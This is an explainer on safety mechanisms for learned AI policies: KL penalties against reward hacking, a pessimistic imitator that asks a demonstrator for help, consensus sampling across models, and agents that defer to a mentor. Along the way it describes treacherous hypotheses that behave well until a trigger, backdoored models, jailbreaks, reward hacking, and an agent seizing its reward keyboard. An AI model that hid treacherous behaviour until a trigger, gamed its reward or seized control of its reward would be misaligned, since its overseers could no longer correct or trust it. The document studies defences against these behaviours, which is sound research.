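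Training now limits how far the model may drift from the version of itself that generated the latest training examples, instead of how far it may drift from a trusted base policy. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't keep the model close to the base policy. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so many small steps can add up to any distance.

Lambert justifies dropping the penalty by arguing that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. He also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. Both points are reasonable explanations of why the models still perform well. They are less reassuring about rare harms, because a checker can have errors too, and a small KL divergence from an imitator guarantees little in unfamiliar situations.

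### Newer tests of the penalty

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested how well a KL penalty prevents over-optimization. A language-model judge supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger model served as the gold standard. Policies trained with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree, according to the stronger one. This agrees with a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score.

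*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with a method that steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to the result. Reward models were more accurate in these regions. The method did better than a KL penalty in several kinds of training, including mathematics with rule-based rewards, where it kept the model from focusing too much on the format of its answers. Resetting the reference model also led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. But each reset makes the current optimized policy the new base policy, so guarantees about bad events based on the original base policy no longer apply.

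Results for image generation are more favourable. In *GARDO* (2025), a model rewarded for legible text in its images learned to produce it at the expense of image quality. *GARDO* describes a conventional KL penalty as effective against such exploitation, though the penalty often slows learning and discourages exploration. The proposed method applies the penalty selectively, based on uncertainty, to avoid restricting the model unnecessarily.

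These experiments test whether a penalty keeps *average* quality from falling when the reward is wrong. A penalty could do this and still allow a rare disaster, or fail to do it without anything dangerous happening. The experiments also don't show how much of any drop in quality comes from the base model being an imitator, since none of them compares an imitator with the policy it imitates.

Another approach is to penalize particular behaviours instead of distance from the base policy. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its scores kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The benchmark results improved when a language model read samples during training and wrote penalties for bad habits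 that the reward model seemed to encourage. This method only addresses habits that the language model notices, whereas a trusted policy was supposed to protect against harms that nobody had thought to list. To keep that protection, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues would retain the KL limit but replace the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree.

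## An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

When the signal first appears, a plain imitator has two hypotheses that fit the record equally well but disagree about what to do, and it chooses between them at random. A single action by the pharmacist could show which one is right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that asks for help in such cases. This *pessimistic* imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability.

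### The algorithm

At each step, the imitator does four things:

1. It weights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, counting only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and forms the *top set*. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The designers choose the threshold α, which lies between 0 and 1.
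3. For each action a, it finds m(a), the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to a.
4. It takes action a with probability m(a). With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ m(a), it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

A smaller α makes the top set larger, so the imitator is more likely to ask for help. The set has at most 1/α members.

Suppose α is 0.01 in the signal example. After twenty phone calls, hypotheses A, B and C have weights of 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27, so all three are in the top set. While there is no signal, A and C give phoning a probability of 1 and B gives it 0.9. The imitator uses the minimum, so it phones with probability 0.9 and asks the pharmacist with probability 0.1. It never takes the risky action, because A gives that action zero probability. When the signal appears, A still gives the risky action zero probability, and C now gives phoning zero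 probability. Both minimums are therefore zero and the imitator is certain to ask, whereas the plain imitator had a 28% chance of taking the risky action. The pharmacist phones, and C's weight drops to zero.

B causes all the requests about ordinary prescriptions, and it leaves the top set once the pharmacist has phoned 36 times. The record already has 20 calls, so B stays for 16 more, which take about 160 prescriptions at one request in ten. After that, the imitator works alone until the signal appears.

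A badly chosen α can make the imitator worse than a plain one. Suppose we swapped the prior weights of A and C and set α to 0.3. After twenty phone calls, A would have 29% of the combined weight of A and C, just below the threshold, so the top set would contain only C. At the signal, the imitator would fill the prescription without asking.

### Why the true policy stays in the top set

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the trusted policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least

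1 − α/w(τ)

The proof follows the inverse of the trusted policy's weight, which starts at 1/w(τ). When the demonstrator takes an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies this inverse by ξ(a)/τ(a), where ξ is the mixture's prediction. Averaging over the demonstrator's choices gives

Σ τ(a) · ξ(a)/τ(a) = Σ ξ(a) ≤ 1

so the inverse weight does not rise on average. By a standard inequality, a positive quantity that starts at 1/w(τ) and does not rise on average has at most an α/w(τ) chance of ever reaching 1/α. Until it does, the trusted policy's weight is above α, which is enough to keep it in the top set. If α is a hundredth of w(τ), the trusted policy stays in with probability at least 99%, however long the imitator runs.

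In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant asked whether treacherous hypotheses could all predict perfectly until the true policy had dropped out of the top set, and only then err together. Cohen answered that this would not happen with a low enough α. A hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true policy never gains weight relative to it, so delaying errors does not help treacherous hypotheses displace the true policy.

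The designers still have to choose α without knowing w(τ). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest a value a few orders of magnitude below w(τ), but say they have no general guidance on estimating w(τ), because it depends on the details of the prior.

### How far the imitator can depart from the trusted policy

While τ is in the top set, m(a) cannot exceed τ(a), because m(a) is a minimum over a set that includes τ. An action a can come about in two ways. The imitator takes it with probability m(a), or it asks with probability θ and the demonstrator takes it with probability τ(a). The total is

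P(a) = m(a) + θ · τ(a) ≤ (1 + θ) · τ(a)

Suppose the top set has two hypotheses. Under the first, the pharmacist phones half the time and otherwise refuses. Under the second, the pharmacist phones half the time and otherwise fills the prescription. The imitator phones with probability 0.5 and asks with probability 0.5. If the first hypothesis is true, the combined probabilities are 0.75 for phoning, 0.25 for refusing and zero for filling. Phoning is 1.5 times as likely as under τ, which is exactly 1 + θ, but any action with zero probability under τ still has zero probability.

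This inequality limits KL(imitator‖τ), the direction of the divergence that a plain imitator leaves open. At each step, the divergence is at most ln(1 + θ), and so at most θ. Over t steps, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that it is at most

s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w(τ))² − ln(1 − α/w(τ)), with s = n · (24/w(τ) + 12) / α³

where n is the number of possible actions. Both policies here are conditional on τ always staying in the top set. The limit grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step tends to zero.

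If the pharmacist never acts at random, the weight of the trusted policy τ never falls, so τ is certain to stay in the top set for any α below w(τ). This policy gives zero probability to every action except the one the pharmacist would take, so the imitator can take only that action by itself. It therefore never departs from the pharmacist's policy, and every bad event is exactly as likely as it would be with the pharmacist in charge.

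This imitator still requires realizability and fairness. The drunk doctors would defeat it too, because the leading hypotheses would agree about how often the pharmacist fills a confirmed prescription, so the imitator would have no reason to ask for help.

When the pharmacist does act at random, the factors of 1 + θ multiply from step to step. Let p be the probability that the bad event B happens within t steps while τ is in the top set throughout. The total risk is then at most p + α/w(τ), and the proof of the main theorem shows that

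ln( p / τ(B) ) ≤ t^(2/3) · (s/p)^(1/3)

Solving this for p gives the result that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call *preserving unlikeliness*. As τ(B) tends to zero, so does p, roughly in proportion to 1/[ln(1/τ(B))]³. This rate is slow, since making B a million times less likely under τ adds only 13.8 to the logarithm. But the limit holds without the upper bound on how bad B is that earlier theorems about imitation required.

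### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and save the pharmacist no work. The guarantee about asking concerns the cubes of the query probabilities:

E[ θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ] ≤ s

The cubes arise because the imitator observes only some of the demonstrator's actions. When a predictor observes every action, the squared disagreement among its leading hypotheses has a finite expected sum. The pessimistic imitator observes the demonstrator's action only with probability θ, which also measures the disagreement, so the proof bounds the expected sum of θ × θ², or θ³.

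If the sum of cubes is finite, requests become rare, but they need not stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. By the end of those steps, it would be asking about once every thousand steps.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the algorithm in a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator specifies four features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations become a hundred times more likely under some wrong set of probabilities than under the right one, which rarely happens when the demonstrator is choosing.

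With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Clients request restaurants at three steps in eight, so the imitator handled about 96% of these requests alone. In one run, it was still very cautious after 1,000 steps. The leading hypothesis gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 22%, but another hypothesis, with about a four-millionth of the leading one's weight, gave it 11%, so the imitator used 11%.

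The example shows that the algorithm can be practical when the hypotheses are few and simple. It does not test the harder part of the problem, because the true policy was included among the hypotheses and none of them changes its behaviour after a signal.

### How loose the theorems are

In the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the policies start with equal weight. The sum of the cubes cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, because each θ is at most 1, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how often the imitator would ask.

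More modest values do not help much. With two actions, w(τ) = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. At one step per second, the theorem would then allow the imitator to ask at every step for 150 million years. For a bad event within 100 steps, the theorem's bound on p falls below 1% only when τ(B) is below about e^(−1.7 × 10⁷), a decimal with more than seven million zeros after the point.

The inequality for a single step gives a better limit than this. Since 1 + θ is at most 2, p is at most 2¹⁰⁰ · τ(B) after 100 steps, which is below 1% when τ(B) is below about 8 × 10⁻³³. With these values, the theorem gives the better limit only after about 10¹⁸ steps. Both limits need another 1% added for the chance that τ leaves the top set. Reducing that chance requires a smaller α, and s grows with the cube of 1/α.

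The trusted history helps because designers can replace the prior weight of τ with its weight at the end of the history. But even if the history had raised that weight to one half, and α were 0.005, s would still be about a billion.

A running total of the query probabilities would give a more useful limit, because the product of the factors 1 + θ is at most e to the power of the sum of the θs. If the designers switched the imitator off before this sum passed 5, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under τ would have a chance of at most about one in seven million while τ remained in the top set. In the travel agency, the sum was presumably near 487, and e⁴⁸⁷ is too large to give a useful limit. The factor 1 + θ also overstates the true ratio most when θ is close to 1, because the demonstrator then makes nearly every choice and the true ratio is close to 1.

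The algorithm is probably much safer than the theorems show. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on w(τ) disappointing. Since α has to be below w(τ), s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(τ), and they do not know whether it has to grow this fast. In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano asked how many requests for help the algorithm would need to keep the risk within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. Cohen thought the algorithm could achieve such a limit but had not proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof technique.

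### How many requests are unavoidable

Christiano showed with a hard case that the number of requests must depend to some extent on w(τ). Suppose an imitator has N deterministic hypotheses with equal weight, one of which is true, and faces N decisions. At one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, only one false hypothesis is wrong, a different one each time. Because one hypothesis disagrees with all the others at every decision, the imitator cannot tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one. The majority is nearly always right, but following it every time leads to the catastrophe. The only safe course is to ask at every decision, so the number of requests is about N, or 1/w(τ).

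With a thousand hypotheses, that means a thousand requests, although a Bayes mixture's total prediction error would be at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. For the pharmacist with a million-bit program, it means 2^1,000,000 requests.

Cohen agreed that the number of requests can be this large, but thought it implausible that the whole learning process would go this way, because most wrong hypotheses would fail early and in large groups. He also expected treacherous hypotheses to err at many of the same moments, since some moments matter much more than others, so one request could eliminate several hypotheses. Christiano objected that competent hypotheses would spread out their errors, because a moment when the imitator is very likely to ask for help is a poor time for treachery. Cohen replied that spreading out would use up the designers' patience, which helps treacherous hypotheses in general but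 not the one that errs and loses its weight.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs fewer requests if designers know more about the prior. It assumes that:

- there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic;
- the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the algorithm can discard anything lighter;
- the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε;
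- a predictor that uses any subset of the other hypotheses is safe;
- asking for help never makes a safe course of action unsafe.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The algorithm outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or if p₁ is zero, and it outputs 1 under the same conditions with p₀ and p₁ swapped. Otherwise it asks for help. A lead of more than ε is safe to follow because the malign hypotheses do not have enough weight to create it.

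When the algorithm asks, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the answer eliminates about half of what remains. After about log(1/ε) requests, the remaining weight is down to about ε. From then on, each request removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, which allows about ε/δ further requests. The total is about

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 2⁻³⁰, this comes to roughly a thousand requests, compared with about a billion for 1/δ. In the signal example without B, the algorithm would not need to ask. The safe action has a weight of 0.5 and the risky one 0.2. If the designers know that the malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most 0.2, they can trust this lead of 0.3.

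But ε/δ is essentially the ratio of treacherous to true weight, which may be far too large for this to work. Christiano also expected that an efficient system would normally run one hypothesis at a time, so running all the rivals too would multiply the computation needed. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the count to grow like ε²/δ², because a treacherous hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error. Kosoy had doubts about two of the assumptions. A sequence of actions from different hypotheses may be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless one. Asking for help can also be unsafe, for example for a car in fast traffic, and Christiano worried that many systems might stop and wait for help at once.

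Computer scientists study the same trade-off in a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) explains that a KWIK learner must decline to predict whenever it might be wrong, which is stricter than the usual requirement that it make few mistakes in total. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a relaxed version that permits a fixed number of wrong predictions, but this version is of little use when a single wrong prediction could be disastrous.

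For K hypotheses that involve chance, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a learner that declines to predict at most about (K/ε²) · ln(K/δ) times, up to a constant factor. Here ε is the allowed error in each prediction, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a hundred equally weighted hypotheses, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 92,000. This suggests that the fourth power of 1/w(τ) is too pessimistic, but the comparison is not exact because the KWIK learner sees the outcome after every prediction, while the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. An error of 0.1 at every step would also be far too large for an imitator that must avoid rare disasters.

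Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the Bayesian weights with an assumption about similarity. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. The agent can ask what the demonstrator would do. The authors assume that an action the demonstrator takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the demonstrator's own choice there, with a loss in safety at most proportional to the distance between the situations.

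This is not enough in general. If the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of cases, in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe tends to one, even when the demonstrator would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, each with its own safe action. There are more regions than requests, so the agent must guess in most of them, and its small risks accumulate.

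Better guarantees are possible if the set of possible policies is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, with occasional random requests for help. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the demonstrator did not take in any earlier request close to the current situation. As the number of steps T grows, both its added risk and its rate of asking tend to zero. If n numbers describe each situation, the added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

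With ten numbers and a million steps, these formulas give an added risk of about 0.5 and a total of about 720,000 requests, so the result is mainly theoretical. It also depends heavily on the measure of distance. Two prescriptions that differ only in whether a notice is on the screen look very similar, and the algorithm will ask about the second only if the measure gives the notice enough weight.

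### Using the pessimistic imitator as a base policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for an optimizer that has to stay within a KL limit. Write ν_α for the probabilities m(a) that the imitator gives to its own actions. While τ is in the top set, ν_α(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action, so

ln( π(a)/ν_α(a) ) ≥ ln( π(a)/τ(a) )

for any optimizing policy π. Averaging over π's actions gives KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖τ). Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted policy itself, which no limit around a plain imitator can ensure.

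With the plain imitator as the base, an optimizer could act riskily forever after the signal with a total KL divergence of 1.30 nats. With the pessimistic imitator as the base, acting riskily at the signal has an infinite KL divergence, because A is in the top set and gives that action zero probability. Similarly, a hypothesis that switches to an optimal planner after some new event can still make the imitator ask for help, but it cannot make the imitator give positive probability to an action that has zero probability under τ.

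The proof requires τ to stay in the top set while the optimizer is acting, so the optimizer's actions must not change the weights. If they did, the optimizer could keep taking an action that the pharmacist takes only occasionally. The weights would then shift toward hypotheses in which the pharmacist always takes that action, and τ might eventually drop out of the top set.

The new base also inherits the weakness of a KL limit around τ, which protects much less against events the pharmacist would very rarely cause than against events the pharmacist would never cause.

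The optimizer has to be able to decline to act. At the signal, both actions have probability zero under ν_α, so any policy that acts there has an infinite divergence. Before the signal, while B is in the top set, their probabilities add up to only 0.9. An optimizer that always acted would add at least 0.105 nats of divergence per prescription and reach a 10-nat limit after about 95 prescriptions. It can avoid this by leaving one prescription in ten to the pharmacist. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving unfinished histories a utility of zero, so that the optimizer acts whenever it can within its limit, and having people available to handle the remaining cases.

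They acknowledge that a continuing need for human help may be a serious drawback, and that any limit of this kind restricts how far the optimizer can surpass people. They hope for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman", and do not offer a way to get the best possible performance. They report no experiments because nobody knew how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently.

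### Ensembles

An obvious approximation is to train several models and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator deferred to the demonstrator when the models in an ensemble disagreed enough, which made it more robust. In 2017, Zhang and Cho trained a separate model to predict the imitator's error, and the imitator asked for help when the predicted error exceeded a threshold. Hoque and colleagues modified this in 2021 so that the imitator, once it started asking, kept asking until the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold. This took more requests in total but interrupted the demonstrator less often. All of these experiments used environments that restart.

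Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant kinds of hypothesis. The guarantee requires at least one member that behaves like the trusted policy. If we drew five hypotheses at random according to their weights after twenty phone calls, we would miss A only about 0.3% of the time. But if the true policy had a weight of 1%, we would need 459 draws for a 99% chance of including it. Trained networks are also not random draws from a posterior. Networks with similar designs and the same training data may all generalize in the same wrong way, in which case they will agree and the imitator will not ask for help when it should.

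### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from k existing models, of which they assume that some number s are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm makes up to R attempts to produce an output:

1. It picks one of the models at random and has it generate a candidate.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to this candidate.
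3. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.

The algorithm abstains if it has accepted nothing after R attempts. With three models and s = 2, a candidate has only a 0.3% chance of acceptance if the models give it probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.898, because one model gives it a far higher probability than the others do.

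The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any set of unsafe outputs, including ones that no inspector could recognize, such as an image with a hidden message. If s and R are both 1, the algorithm outputs each candidate with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and otherwise abstains. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, with the k models as the top set. The imitator also learns each time it asks for help, because the demonstrator's answer changes the weights. Consensus sampling has no demonstrator, and abstaining does not change the models.

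Larger values of s make it harder for one bad model to block every candidate. If each attempt accepts a candidate with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the maximum number of attempts. Designers can reduce abstentions by increasing R, but this also raises the upper limit on the risk. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, Z is at least 0.1, so the chance of abstaining is at most about 35% with ten attempts and 1.5% with forty.

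The main difficulty is getting enough overlap between models. Kalai and colleagues note that harmless language models may share very little probability on any particular long answer because they word things differently, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Short answers, such as yes or no, are more promising. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so risks can build up over repeated use, and it does not cover harms that arise only over several interactions.

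Consensus sampling protects better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A model with a planted backdoor behaves like hypothesis C, since it is harmless until a trigger appears in its input. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models to defeat the method. But jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safety training, often work on many models at once, and the models' agreement then offers no protection.

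Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B, using 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four.

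This was an easy test, and the experimenters partly acknowledge that by calling it a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it easy to detect. Thirty trials without an unsafe image are also compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful and that colluding unsafe models can distort the acceptance probabilities. The paper proposes an alternative that always answers. If R attempts fail, it takes the candidates that came closest to acceptance and picks the one with the highest total probability under the n − s models that favour it most, where n is now the number of models. The limit on the risk becomes

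R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U)

where μ(U) is the safe models' average risk and ρ(U) is the probability that the forced choice is unsafe. The paper argues that the second term is negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. It does, but only once R is large compared with 1/Z, and Z may itself be exponentially small for long answers. If the models hardly overlap, nearly all the weight falls on ρ(U), which the theorem does not limit. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than consensus sampling in its experiments, but its rule forces an answer in exactly the cases where a pessimistic imitator would call the pharmacist.

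## Agents that hand control to a trusted mentor

Designers who want a machine to outperform the people it learns from can use the trusted policy as a *mentor*. The agent plans for itself, maximizing reward according to a Bayes mixture over environments, and hands control to the mentor in unfamiliar situations. In familiar ones it doesn't have to imitate the mentor, so it can do better. For example, an agent running the pharmacy might find a faster way to handle routine prescriptions but hand control to the pharmacist when the signal first appeared.

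### Why the agent needs a mentor

An agent in an unknown environment has to explore to find the best strategy, but some experiments are irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every computable environment, the expected future reward of such an agent eventually approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. They prove that any such agent will try every computable behaviour again and again in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

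To see why, suppose that an agent presses a certain switch three times and would never press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has experienced but gives maximal reward forever after the fourth press. In that environment, the agent would stay well below the best achievable reward, so it was not asymptotically optimal after all. (The proof assumes that the true environment does not itself offer near-maximal reward forever.)

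It follows that every event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction. A real-world agent that can no longer cause its own destruction must have lost much of its power to act, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

AIXI avoids this result because it is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring too soon. In one example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1/2 or try an alternative that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step. The alternative is worth trying at the start, but after a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever give that reward is only 1 in 103, and the agent does best never to try it again.

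A mentor can do the exploring instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a complex environment, a human mentor may avoid many dangerous sequences of actions without recognizing the danger, simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. But when Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes ordinary expected reward, so it may still do something new and harmful that earns high reward.

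### Assuming the worst about anything new

The agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 is pessimistic about its own plans. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models, which are its hypotheses about the environment, and keeps the leading ones until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight.
2. It finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts for each plan, and picks the plan with the best worst case.
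3. It draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world.
4. It hands over control if the mentor's reward exceeds its own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability of handing over tends to zero. The safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of it in which all rewards are zero once E has happened. As with an imitator's switching hypotheses, the ratio of the two weights, c_E, stays fixed until E happens. If β is close enough to one, μ_E is among the leading models, and any action that brings about E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore picks something else or lets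 the mentor choose. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / ( c_E · w(μ) )

A trusted history can raise w(μ), as it raises w(τ) for an imitator, but β must still be very close to 100%. If the history raises w(μ) to one half and c_E is 2⁻²⁰, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of about 99.9999995%.

In an online post about the agent, Cohen gives the example "everyone is probably about to be dead". Designers do not have to define such an event, but they need an upper limit on how hard it is to compute. The theorem covers only the action that completes E. If an action leads to E ten steps later, the agent is guaranteed to avoid it only if "this will probably lead to E" is an event simple enough for the world-models to compute.

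Cohen expects much less pessimism to be enough in some important cases. Suppose an agent thinks its reward might depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary maximizer that believed the keyboard hypothesis would have a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that took both hypotheses seriously would expect a takeover to displease the operators, so it would do better to satisfy them and let them press the keys. Rohin Shah, in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, was less sure that one setting of β could be both safe and useful. He noted that a β high enough to inspire confidence might make the agent always defer to the mentor.

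No amount of pessimism turns the agent into a copy of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. If the mentor made every choice, an observer would be unlikely ever to become 99% sure that the choices are biased, but with the agent this is certain to happen. Yet by the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that first brings it about. Both results can hold only if the agent's choices bring the observer close to 99% and the mentor's own toss then brings the observer to 99%. Designers therefore need a mentor who avoids bad events even in situations the agent has created.

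### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect with a simpler agent. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal mixture ξ includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that a new plan could gain it little and lose it a lot. The approach is called "golden handcuffs", after pay so generous that an employee will not risk leaving.

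The agent values a plan by its expected discounted reward. With a discount factor γ, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and the total is scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. Unless a mentor is already partway through a turn, the agent does this at step t:

1. It calculates V, the highest value it could achieve under ξ.
2. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses this action.
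3. Whatever V is, with probability t^(−1/3) a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that maximizes value under ξ.

Even a very small probability of permanent loss is enough to set off the trigger at −1. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, V is at most 1 − (L + 1) · p. With L at a million, V is −1 or lower once p reaches about two in a million.

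The random turns prevent the agent from overlooking a good strategy that a mentor knows. They have to be frequent enough to provide evidence about the mentors but rare enough not to reduce performance much. If their probability fell like t^(−a), the number of random turns in the first T steps would grow like T^(1−a), while the proof's penalty for scarce evidence would grow like T^(2a). At a = 1/3, both grow like T^(2/3).

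This gives the main performance result, a bound on the number of steps at which some mentor would do better than the agent from then on by at least ε. For any ε above zero, the expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), provided the mentors in the comparison have a non-negligible chance of selection. Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear *regret*, but it counts these steps, not the reward the agent has lost since the start.

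The limit matters only after many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random turns alone would put a mentor in charge about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

### Which moments count as new

The safety result depends on how easily a program could pick out the present moment. The *stopping complexity* of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the record from the beginning and halts exactly at the end of that history, without reading further. If a condition E has just become true for the n-th time, such a program needs only a test for E and the number n, so

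stopping complexity ≤ K(E) + K(n) + a constant

Suppose the year 2040 arrives around step ten million. A test for 2040 took 11 bits in an earlier example, so the stopping complexity is at most 11 bits plus a constant. An ordinary prescription a few weeks later may have no shorter description than its step number, which takes about 32 bits. If the designers set L between the levels corresponding to these figures, the mentor will take over at the new year, and the agent may handle the ordinary prescription.

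The proof again uses hypotheses that switch. For each program that halts at the present moment, the universal mixture contains environments that fit the whole record and give a reward of −L forever from that moment on. The shorter the program, the more weight they have. When the moment is simple enough, they bring V down to −1 or lower, so the mentor acts. If an action would itself create such a moment, V would be −1 or lower after that action. The agent acts only when its best option is above −1, so it chooses something else. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that for some constant C, if

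L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the optimizer is never the first to take an action that meets the condition E. E has to be *decidable*, meaning that some program can always determine whether a history meets it.

Switching hypotheses, which were the main weakness for an imitator, provide the protection here. The guarantee is also stronger than the one from 2020, because it holds with certainty and its proof doesn't require the true environment to be among the hypotheses, although the performance result does require this. A larger L can extend the protection beyond the first occurrence. If L is a thousand times larger than the formula requires, mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the optimizer can cause it.

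The same theorem implies a long delay before the optimizer can act. Every step meets the condition "another step has passed", so any moment has a description about as long as its step number. Applying the theorem to that condition shows that guarding against a 30-bit event keeps the optimizer from acting for about the first 2.4 million steps, ignoring the few bits needed for a test that is always true. At 200 prescriptions a day, that is 33 years. In effect, the agent needs a trusted history of that length before it starts, and each extra bit of K(E) nearly doubles the length required.

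The guarantee therefore can't cover complex conditions in practice. Suppose a pharmacy stocks 1,000 drugs and 100 particular pairs are dangerous together. If nothing simpler than a list identifies those pairs, the list takes about 1,370 bits, and no mentor could work long enough to make the guarantee apply to it. A single pair takes only 19 bits to pick out from the half a million possible pairs, and perhaps 11 more to test whether someone has just dispensed it. With L set for 30 bits, the optimizer would never be the first to dispense any pair, whether dangerous or harmless.

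### The limitations its designers list

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this inability to tell good novelty from bad. If an outcome is simple to describe but takes superhuman performance that no mentor can manage, the agent will not achieve it either. More capable or adventurous mentors might help, if someone could verify that they were safe. Other limitations are:

- **Computation.** The agent is not computable. Restricting it to events that a program can decide quickly would make it computable but still very slow.
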